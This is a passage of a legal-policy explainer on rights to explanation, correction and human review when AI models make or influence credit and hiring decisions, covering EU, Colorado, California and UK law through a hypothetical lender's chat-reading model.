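In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One amendment would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. It would also allow a company to rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

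EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects to both changes, arguing that the first replaces a prohibition with a permission and the second greatly widens companies' discretion. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also opposes moving away from the general ban. The first objection seems weaker, because "allowed only if" and "forbidden unless" have the same logical effect, particularly now that the CJEU has read Article 22 as a prohibition. But a court might still interpret exceptions to a ban more narrowly than conditions of a permission.

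The second change matters more. Under the Commission's wording, the lender with 200 applications a month would no longer have to explain why its staff could not read them. Supporters of the change want legal certainty, and they have a point. A human could always read a loan application, so the contract exception would never apply if that possibility ruled out automation. But under the 2018 guidelines, an alternative rules out automation only if it would be effective as well as less intrusive.

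The Council, which represents the member states' governments, first dropped the idea from the compromise text it circulated on 20 February. EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By May, a different rewrite of Article 22 was back. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, restores the "right not to be subject" and keeps the three safeguards and the stricter rule for special category data. Its preamble still includes the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision even though a human could make it, and adds that if several automated methods are equally effective, the company should use the less intrusive one.

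That addition could help people whose lenders read their chats. An applicant could no longer argue that the lender should have used a loan officer, but she could argue that it should have used a scorecard based on payslips, because the scorecard predicts repayment just as well as a model that reads her conversation. She would probably need a regulator to compare the two methods, since the lender would have the data.

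### Other changes that would affect chat data

The Commission also wanted information to count as personal data only for a company that can identify the person. A vendor that received transcripts under code numbers could then have claimed that the GDPR did not apply to its labels. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected this change. Under the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, if the vendor returns "4471: possible depression" to a lender that can look up customer 4471, both the transfer and the lender's use of the label count as processing personal data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a critique from supporters of the reform, complained that the Council would deliver less than the Commission had proposed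 and that the Commission's definition only reflected existing case law.

Another amendment would let AI developers process special category data that ends up in their systems incidentally. The May draft's preamble excludes sensitive data collected through users' prompts, so a company could not use this exception to justify keeping what a user typed about her depression.

The Commission would also have let companies refuse requests for access to one's own data from people who "abuse" the right for purposes other than data protection. A lender might have used this against an applicant who wanted her file to dispute a refusal. The June draft sets a much stricter test, requiring the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. However, the May preamble gives as one example a request intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a lender might try to apply that to a borrower who is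 preparing to sue.

In a June note on the Omnibus, the Council's presidency argued that simplification should not revise the GDPR's core principles, and that the lack of an impact assessment had made the proposal harder to examine. Governments had planned to agree on a position that month, but Germany and seven others asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the Czech technology association AAVIT. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the governments agreed on a position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against.

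In June the presidency rejected a separate article that would have let companies process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of their "legitimate interest". *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes such an article in the October version. The article would make it easier to develop and run AI with chat data, but it would not by itself justify an automated refusal or a health label, because legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions in Article 22 or Article 9. Coverage of the October agreement focused on AI training and cookie banners, and the June wording of Article 22 may also have changed.

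The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments that members have tabled on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps in Parliament still far apart in early October. Until the two institutions agree, the current Article 22 applies. The SCHUFA ruling would probably still hold after a rewrite, because the Commission's version and the Council's drafts all keep the phrase the court interpreted, "a decision based solely on automated processing".

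## Dun and Bradstreet Austria and the rights to explanation and correction in EU law

The SCHUFA judgment made a credit bureau responsible for explaining its own scores, but did not settle how much it has to explain. The Court of Justice answered that question in February 2025, in a dispute over a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The case concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an automated decision covered by Article 22.

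### The phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice of the EU in 2025, began when a mobile operator refused a contract to a woman identified as CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The company sued, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand her score. The company disclosed nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so CK took the city to court.

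The Vienna court saw signs that the explanation was false as well as lacking in detail. According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, yet the profile that led to the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert advised the court that the company should disclose the personal data it had used, its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended disclosing a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required these disclosures.

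### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice of the EU held that people have a right to an explanation of both how the automated process works and its result in their case. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, briefly and in terms they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. People must be able to tell which of their data the company used, and a complicated process does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough for a profile like CK's.

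The Court reasoned that people have a right to contest a solely automated decision, and cannot do so properly without understanding why it went against them. The words "actually applied" serve the same purpose by effectively requiring that the explanation be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK one result and the operator another, it would have to give her the real profile and explain why the two differed.

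CK did not win everything the expert had recommended. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Companies can no longer refuse access just by invoking a trade secret, but the person depends on a regulator or judge to find out whether an explanation is true. CK had reason to be suspicious because her score was implausibly good, but she would have found it much harder to notice a false explanation that matched the refusal. She also waited more than five years after the 2019 ruling for the judgment that clarified what it entitled her to.

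### An explanation of the loan refusal

Suppose the hypothetical loan applicant lives in the EU and software refused her without any human involvement. With the invented figures used earlier, an explanation that met the court's standard might read:

> Our software refused your loan application, and no member of staff took part. It used your application form, your credit record and your conversation with our online assistant on 3 March. A language model read the conversation and recorded "unstable income", because you wrote that you were between contracts, and "possible depression", because you wrote that you were sleeping badly. A second model then estimated a 74% chance that you would repay the loan. We lend at 80% or above. If our records had shown regular contract work, the estimate would have been 83%. Without the entry on depression, it would have been 76%.

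She learns more from this letter than from the US labels notice, because it links each label to a message and shows how the label affected the result. She can see that she should dispute the income label first. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her personal data, including data the company generated, so she could ask for the transcript and both labels.

A lender that wanted to disclose less might write only "If your income had been higher and more regular, we would have approved your loan." The court mentioned counterfactuals with approval, and this one is true, but it would probably fail the requirement that the applicant understand which data were used, because she could not tell from it that the lender had used her chat.

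Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access* reports a March 2026 ruling that a company may refuse an access request made solely to obtain compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. Someone who wants her file to contest a lender's refusal of credit has a different aim, though she would be wise to state it in the request.

### Where a language model gets in the way

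The lender can easily check the end of the letter by changing one field and running the scoring model again. The words "because you wrote that you were between contracts" are much harder to check. The lender knows that the message was in the conversation and that the model produced the label, but not that the message caused the label. The label may have come from the date she mixed up, or from hesitant wording throughout. The lender could ask the model for its reason, but a later section covers experiments on how far such answers can be trusted.

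The lender could also delete the message and run the model again. If the model infers "unstable income" in 18 of 20 runs with the full transcript and in 15 of 20 without "between contracts", the message explains little, and the letter would mislead her. Finding the true cause may mean deleting messages in combination, and if she sent 12 messages, there are 4,095 combinations (2¹² − 1). Software could search through them, but it might find a dozen partial influences, none of them decisive. The court requires an explanation to be both faithful and concise, and a complete account of those influences would be faithful but hardly concise.

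If the lender's supplier has replaced the model since March, the lender can no longer rerun the procedure "actually applied". It would need to have saved the model's version, its settings and the exact text the model received.

A language model is in one respect easier to explain than older software, because the lender has to instruct it in ordinary words. An instruction such as "mark income as unstable if the applicant has no current contract" is surely one of the principles applied. An applicant whose contract starts next month could read it and understand at once why that contract did not help her. If the lender claimed that the instruction was a trade secret, it would have to show it to the authority or a court.

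If the language model refused her directly, without filling in any fields, the lender would have no list of factors to start from. It could only edit the chat and see which edits changed the answer. A system's complexity does not excuse the lender from explaining the decision, so a lender that cannot give a faithful account has to choose a simpler system or put a person in charge of the decision. If that person genuinely decides, the lender probably no longer owes her an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

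### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, partly fills that gap. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person has a right to clear and meaningful explanations, from the organisation using an AI system, of the system's part in a decision about her and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to the Act, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness or chooses among job applicants. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

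Article 86 of the AI Act is not limited to solely automated decisions, so its right to an explanation also applies when a loan officer or recruiter makes the decision with a model's help. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, as the Consumer Credit Directive does for consumer loans.

| Refusal | Who decided | Where the right to an explanation comes from |
|---|---|---|
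| Any loan or job | Software alone | Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR |
| Consumer loan | An officer, using a model's summary | Consumer Credit Directive |
| Mortgage | An officer, using a model's summary | Article 86, once it applies |
| Job | A recruiter, using a model's ranking | Article 86, once it applies |

An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc shortly before the EU adopted the Act called the added value of its right to an explanation questionable if the GDPR already contains one, but still predicted that it would be useful. The doubt is reasonable for fully automated refusals, but not for the cases in the last two rows of the table. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the standard from CK's case should also apply to Article 86, since both rights exist to help people use their other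 rights. It also wants companies to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate proposal from the pending changes to the GDPR. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86's own date has not formally moved, because the postponed rules are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed rules include the one that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, and until that rule applies, a lender can argue that Article 86 has nothing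 to apply to.

A transitional provision strengthens the lender's argument. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most high-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules start come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this keeps every such system now in use outside Article 86 until at least December 2027, and for longer if its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Lenders tend to replace language models often, so the exemption may not last long if a replacement counts as a significant change. For now, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

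### Whether an opinion can be inaccurate

An explanation may show the applicant that a label is wrong. Article 16 of the GDPR entitles her to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 5 obliges companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purposes of the processing. These rules help her only if a model's opinion of her can be inaccurate.

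The Court of Justice considered whether opinions about a person are personal data in two cases under the GDPR's predecessor. In *YS* (C-141/12, 2014), people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see an internal note in which an official had analysed their case. The court held that the facts about them in the note were personal data but the legal analysis was not, partly because applicants cannot check a legal analysis for accuracy and have it corrected. A lender could use the same reasoning to argue that "unstable income" is its analysis and therefore not personal data.

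*Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) makes that difficult. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his script. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments that relate to a person. "Unstable income" is much more like an examiner's comment than an analysis of immigration law. In CK's case, the court also treated the credit profile as something she had a right to see.

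Nowak could not use the right to correction to improve his answers. The court held that accuracy depends on why the data was collected. An exam script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day, and a wrong answer records that accurately. The data would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts or lost part of one, or if the comments did not properly record the examiner's assessment.

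Under the 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the right to correction covers profiling. People can challenge both the data used to build a profile and the profile itself. In one example, a surgery's computer places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. Even if he never gets it, the entry is not necessarily inaccurate, because it states only a likelihood. He may still add a supplementary statement, which could draw on a better medical system that uses more data.

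### Testing the two labels

The lender uses "unstable income" to judge whether the applicant can repay over the life of the loan. If the label describes her earnings, three years of steady invoices show that it is inaccurate. The lender may reply that the label only records the model's estimate, and records it accurately. She still has several answers under *Nowak*. Her partner may have typed the message, an error like mixing up two exam scripts. The system may have cut off the transcript before she mentioned her next contract. Or the model may have written "income uncertain until April" while the database accepted only "stable" or "unstable", in which case the record misstates the model's assessment.

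The label can also become inaccurate as it gets older. Nowak's exam script remained a true record of one day, but a lender uses its label to predict the future. If the applicant starts the contract in April and applies again in September, a label from March is out of date, and Article 5 requires companies to keep data up to date where necessary.

The lender can rely on the heart disease example to defend the entry "possible depression". In the earlier invented example, 32% of the people flagged had the trait, so "possible" is statistically correct, and proving that she is well would not make the entry inaccurate. However, the heart disease example assumes sound statistics. The GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they meet the accuracy principle, and a lender that has never measured how often its flag is right cannot show that the entry is accurate.

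She has to contribute evidence too. In a 2025 case about a refugee's gender in a Hungarian register (C-247/23), the Court of Justice held that authorities may ask a person for the evidence reasonably needed to show that an entry is wrong, but may not demand proof of surgery. By analogy, a lender could ask her for invoices but could not reasonably demand proof that depression was never possible.

Her better argument against the health label is that the lender had no right to create it without her explicit consent. If the processing was unlawful, Article 17 entitles her to have the label erased whether or not it is true.

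Britain's data protection regulator, which applies similar rules, advises organisations to label AI inferences as statistically informed guesses and to record where they came from. The entry might then read "model estimate, 3 March, based on one remark about sleep, 32% likely". A careful loan officer would probably ignore it, but a scoring model would still use it unless someone changed the model's input.

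Supplementary statements have the same limit as the 100-word statements in US credit files, but a language model can read them. If the lender reran the labelling step on the chat and her statement together, "my next contract starts on 1 April" might well change the result. Article 16 does not expressly require the lender to rerun the step. She can use Article 18 to have the lender suspend most uses of a disputed label while it checks the label. If the lender corrects the label, Article 19 generally requires it to tell everyone it sent the label to.

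### Two complaints about ChatGPT

A lender can edit a field in a database more easily than it or its supplier can change what a language model will produce next time. Two complaints by noyb against OpenAI are relevant to this problem.

In the first case, a public figure asked ChatGPT for his birthday and repeatedly got a wrong date. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that, according to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said that correction was impossible. noyb complained to the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024. The case then moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment, and reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025. noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, listed no later step and still showed it as pending in December 2025.

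The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT falsely said had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. The Irish authority took the lead on this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026. noyb's records therefore include no ruling on whether a provider may answer a correction request by saying that it cannot comply.

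Dawn reports that ChatGPT now searches the internet and no longer calls Holmen a murderer, though noyb says the false data remains in the system. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports noyb's concern that the claim may persist in training data, which is hard to assess from outside. The model seems to have invented the story, so there may never have been a source document to delete. Other false claims may have one, since the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the sources of OpenAI's training data could include false statements about people.

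OpenAI could argue from *Nowak* that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce plausible text, so a false sentence is not inaccurate for that purpose. In 2024, a taskforce of EU data protection authorities acknowledged that OpenAI processes the data to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide accurate facts, but noted that users are likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as true. It concluded that warning users about errors does not satisfy the accuracy principle. The argument would be even weaker for a lender, which uses the model's output because it expects the output to be informative about the applicant.

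The lender in the hypothetical case also has an easier task than OpenAI, because it only needs to stop one transcript from producing the same label again, without removing anything from the model. Suppose it changes the applicant's label from "unstable income" to "regular contract work" in April and deletes nothing else. When she applies again in September, the system rereads the stored chat and may restore the old label. To make the correction last, the lender could delete the chat, give the model her contract along with it, or store the corrected entry where the model cannot overwrite it.

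## Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions

In most of the United States, a lender that refuses someone must give reasons but does not have to reconsider, and an employer often has to do neither. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, goes further for decisions that software influences on or after 1 January 2027. It gives people notice that software is involved, an explanation of what the software did if the decision goes against them, a way to see and correct their data, and a review by a person where that is "commercially reasonable".

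### The 2024 act that never took effect

The act replaces Senate Bill 24-205, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes as the first US law to impose broad obligations on developers and users of "high-risk" AI. Legislators abandoned that law after two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit (National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026). A state working group published a draft replacement in March 2026. Senators introduced the new bill on 1 May and gave it final approval on 12 May, by 34 votes to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

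According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new act drops the old one's duties of care and risk assessment and relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Companies had found the old duties burdensome, but a risk assessment might have shown a lender that its "possible depression" flag was usually wrong before the lender refused anyone. Under the new act, it is more likely that individual applicants will have to discover the error themselves by asking.

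### Which decisions count

The act covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A lender therefore cannot avoid the act just by having a loan officer make the final decision, as it sometimes can under Article 22 of the GDPR. The act also covers worse terms if they are likely to limit a person's access to the loan or job, whereas Regulation B does not treat a more expensive loan as adverse action once the applicant accepts it. The act does not exempt small companies (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

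Lenders will sometimes argue that the officer would have refused the applicant anyway. An interim draft of the attorney general's rules, dated 6 October, would presume that an output influenced the decision if the officer saw it and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful officer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is logically correct, but a lender can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, which the applicant cannot access.

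The act does not cover software that only summarizes information for a person to review, provided it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the decision. A summary for the loan officer that included "she wrote that she is between contracts" would be exempt, but replacing that with the label "unstable income" would end the exemption. This gives lenders a reason to prefer summaries to labels. Summaries would usually help applicants, because the officer would see something close to their own words, but not if they included only the remarks that counted against the applicant.

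The act also excludes advertising and "differentiated product recommendations". If a chatbot inferred from someone's messages that they had money trouble and recommended only expensive credit cards, the act would probably not require any notice to them.

### What the applicant would learn

The notice before use can be a link or a posting near the application form. It must state that the lender uses such software and explain how to get more information, but it need not mention that a model will read the chat.

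If the lender refuses the applicant, it has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it. The lender must also explain her rights and how she can find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The version number would help if she later wanted the lender to rerun the model. The lender may withhold trade secrets but must tell her if it does.

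Unlike the 2024 act, the 2026 act does not require the lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), dated 11 August, would restore this requirement. A company that relied on an inference would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. For example, an employer might have to write, "We did not invite you to an interview, mainly because our software inferred from your chat with our recruiting assistant that you are an introvert."

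A company that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would be in breach. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, concludes that employers could not use a tool whose vendor cannot supply those reasons. If the final rules keep this provision, it could rule out many uses of language models, depending on how much accuracy the attorney general demands.

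The refused borrower would be told less than the job applicant. Under the August draft, a lender that sends her a proper Regulation B notice only has to add instructions for getting more information and an explanation of her rights. She might still be told nothing more about the reason than "stability of income." The draft seems more lenient than the act, which accepts a federal notice only if it also meets Colorado's own requirements, including the description of the software's role.

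She could get the rest by asking. Both drafts treat scores, predictions and other inferences as personal data that the lender must hand over on request, although federal credit reporting law lets agencies leave most scores out of a person's file. The August draft also requires the lender to disclose every input about her. She would see "unstable income", her score of 0.74 and "possible depression", even though deleting that last label would not have changed the refusal. The lender would have to name its sources, so she would learn whether the information came from its own assistant or from another company.

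Crenshaw wants lenders to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, because people could use the scores themselves to work out a company's model and commit fraud. That is a real risk if thousands of applicants coordinate and compare results. But a single applicant who learns that a model classified her income as unstable can work out very little about the model, and without knowing that classification she has nothing specific to dispute.

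### Facts can be corrected, but not opinions

After an adverse outcome, a person can have "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" personal data corrected. The signed act keeps the original bill's exception, so companies do not have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Legislators did not define these terms, and the October draft repeats them.

The applicant can correct the recorded words if her partner typed them or the system garbled them. Under the August draft, her own statement would be enough if the lender got the data from someone else and has no documents to support the data. This standard is much easier to meet than the GDPR's right to correction, which generally requires objective evidence. The lender would then have to repeat the decision with the corrected data.

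She cannot correct her score or a label such as "likely to miss payments," which is plainly a prediction. "Unstable income" is less clear. The act's definition of automated decision-making technology lists "predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores," but the exception repeats only predictions and scores from that list. She could argue that legislators left classifications out on purpose, and that "unstable income" is a classification that three years of invoices prove wrong. The lender would answer that such a classification is simply an opinion in a different format. The text supports her reading better than the lender's when a label describes the past, but "possible depression" looks more like an opinion.

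A file is not inaccurate just because it lacks a signed contract that the assistant never asked about, and Colorado's correction right, unlike the GDPR's, does not expressly cover incomplete data. The person contesting the decision would have to present the contract in a human review.

Banks may also be exempt from the correction right, because the act ties it to Colorado's general privacy law, which exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy law. For corrections, the act overrides three of the general law's exemptions, but apparently not this one. A person seeking a correction could reply that the act names lending as one of the fields it covers, and that legislators would be unlikely to do so if they meant to exempt banks from one of its main rights.

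### The exclusion for general chatbots

The act excludes technology that talks with consumers to inform them, answer questions or generate content, but only if it is not contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended for use in consequential decisions. It must also have an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its content in such decisions. A policy that prohibits this only when there is no human supervision might not be enough.

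The lender's assistant in the hypothetical case would not qualify for the exemption, because the lender set up its system to turn the conversation into inputs for a loan decision. If the assistant only answers questions and a separate model reads the transcripts, the assistant might be exempt, but the law would still cover the model.

A general chatbot would usually qualify for the exclusion, so its maker would owe a user nothing under the act for the traits it inferred while chatting with her. That changes if someone uses the chatbot to judge her. In an unverified Reddit story, an interviewer had a candidate's ChatGPT history analyzed and intended to use the output for a hiring decision. The exclusion should not protect the employer in that case, because the condition refers to what "a person" intended, not only what the developer intended. A court might instead look at the chatbot's purpose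 as a product. An employer could then avoid the act by using a consumer chatbot to make decisions in breach of its terms of use. That would be odd, and the attorney general could prevent it with an example in the rules.

A chatbot company that sold "unstable income" labels to lenders could not rely on its usage policy, because it would be marketing the labels for a use the policy prohibits.

### A reviewer who does not default to the output

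The act's definition of meaningful human review is more specific than anything in Article 22 of the GDPR. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to change the decision, consider "relevant, available primary evidence", and understand the software's limits and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer also may not "default to the system output".

The requirement of primary evidence is probably the most useful one for applicants. The transcript is an obvious example of such evidence, so a review based only on the model's labels would not meet the definition. The ban on defaulting is harder to apply because it concerns how the reviewer thinks, and a high rate of agreement with the software proves little. The August draft would require lenders to record when each review took place, what evidence was available and the reasons for the decision, and would bar reviewers from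 using automated decision software. Dozens of identical justifications written a minute apart would be fairly strong evidence of defaulting.

Under the draft, how much the reviewer must consider depends on how the applicant words her request. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer need only check that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the cutoff. A lender could treat the applicant the same way if she only complained that the decision was unfair. If she writes that the software lacked important information and attaches her contract, the draft indicates that the reviewer should consider whether the contract changes the outcome. The reviewer must answer within 45 days and give reasons specific to her evidence.

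Companies owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft makes the company prove that a review is unreasonable, after weighing factors such as the harm, whether it can be reversed, the company's size and the cost. It presumes that a review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, such as housing. Most loan refusals would not qualify for this presumption, because people can apply elsewhere. If a review took an officer half an hour and cost $25, a lender would struggle to show that it was unreasonable for a $20,000 loan, but would have an easier case for a store card with a $300 limit.

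The signed act requires a reviewer to be trained and to have authority to override, and it also sets conditions on primary evidence and on defaulting. Crenshaw overlooks those conditions in objecting that the draft's standards for reviewers exceed the act. The objection is fairer for details absent from the act, such as the preference for a reviewer who does not report to the original decision-maker.

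### Enforcement and the unfinished rules

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. If the lender ignores the applicant's request for a review, she can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A lender might therefore review her case only after the attorney general intervenes, and still pay no penalty. Legislators gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee to enforce a law that covers lenders, landlords, employers and schools across the state.

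A person affected by an automated decision keeps her rights under other laws, including the right to sue for discrimination, and complying with the act is not a defense for the company. In a discrimination case under state law, a court divides the fault between the company that used the software and the one that developed it. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other.

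The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 and does not appear to have adopted them as of early December 2026. The timetable in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* ended with a public hearing and a deadline for comments on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups used the process to ask for more time and to complain of conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw wants at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw argues that companies cannot plan around a non-binding promise. The complaint is reasonable because the final rules are due so close to the start date, but a delay would also leave applicants without details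 such as the right to see inferences.

Consumer groups think the drafts are too weak. The privacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed comments arguing that companies could use some provisions to evade responsibility. In Contestability's comment *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asks for reasons specific to each decision and records of what reviewers actually considered. The drafts already go some way toward both, but the act lets the attorney general enforce them and gives applicants no way to do so.

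### California and the United Kingdom

California's regulations on automated decision-making apply from the same day as Colorado's act, but they cover fewer systems. They apply only if software makes a decision without human involvement, meaning that no one with the authority to change the result understands the output and reviews it with other relevant information. Companies must tell people beforehand which categories of personal information affect the output, and on request must disclose the output and how they used it. They must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that only assess someone's ability to do a job, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Customers of a vendor like Eightfold would probably try to use this exception.

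California treats inferences more generously. Its privacy law counts them as personal information when a company uses them to profile someone's characteristics, attitudes, intelligence or aptitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even if the company generated them internally. The law's general right to correction has no exception for opinions or scores, but a company may refuse to correct an entry that is more likely than not accurate. In the earlier invented example, only 32% of the flagged people had the trait, so an entry reading "depressed" would not meet that standard, though "possible depression" might.

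California's privacy law would do little for the hypothetical borrower, because it does not apply to personal information covered by federal financial privacy law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's act covers several kinds of data that California's rules exempt.

The United Kingdom has loosened its rules on automated decisions, which used to match the GDPR's. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A company may now automate most significant decisions without a contract, explicit consent or a special law, but it must give the person information about the decision and let her respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use special category data, so an automated refusal based on an inference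 of "possible depression" could be unlawful, while one based on "unstable income" would only trigger the safeguards.

British courts are less certain than EU courts to treat the depression label as health data. The EU rulings on sensitive inferences came after the end of 2020, as did the SCHUFA and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgments, so British courts may consider them but do not have to follow them.

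| | Colorado | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 5 February 2026 |
| Decisions covered | Software materially influences the decision | Software replaces human decision-making | No meaningful human involvement |
| Correction | Inaccurate facts, but not opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations | Inaccurate personal information, including inferences used in a profile | Inaccurate or incomplete personal data |
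| Review or appeal | Human review, where commercially reasonable | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| Who can enforce | Attorney general | Privacy agency and attorney general | Regulator, or the person in court |

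## What regulators found when they inspected hiring tools

A rejected applicant can rarely check whether a company respects her rights over automated decisions, but an inspector can ask for the company's files. US examiners have done this with credit card lenders. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has examined both the companies that build hiring software and the employers that use it. Hiring also comes closest to the hypothetical loan case, because some employers already score applicants on what they type to a chatbot and reject them based on the score.

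### How typed answers become a score

The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes how automated recruitment usually works. A candidate submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's software looks for certain words, skills or qualifications and gives the application a score or rank. If the score falls below a threshold, the software may reject the candidate before a recruiter reads the application.

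In a chat-based interview, candidates type answers to set questions, and a model rates the answers for qualities such as adaptability or resourcefulness. Recruiters set how much each quality counts for the role, as the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains. In the simplest design, the overall score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the model's rating of a quality and w is the weight the recruiter gave it. An invented candidate might score as follows.

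| Quality | Rating of her answers | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Adaptability | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Resourcefulness | 60 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Total | | | 67 |

If the employer marks candidates green at 70 points or more, she just misses. She would have passed if the model had rated her adaptability at 60, or if the recruiter had weighted teamwork at 0.6 and adaptability at 0.2. The weights are a judgement about the job and don't depend on her answers. Candidates usually see neither the ratings nor the weights, so she could not tell which to dispute.

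### How vendors test their own tools

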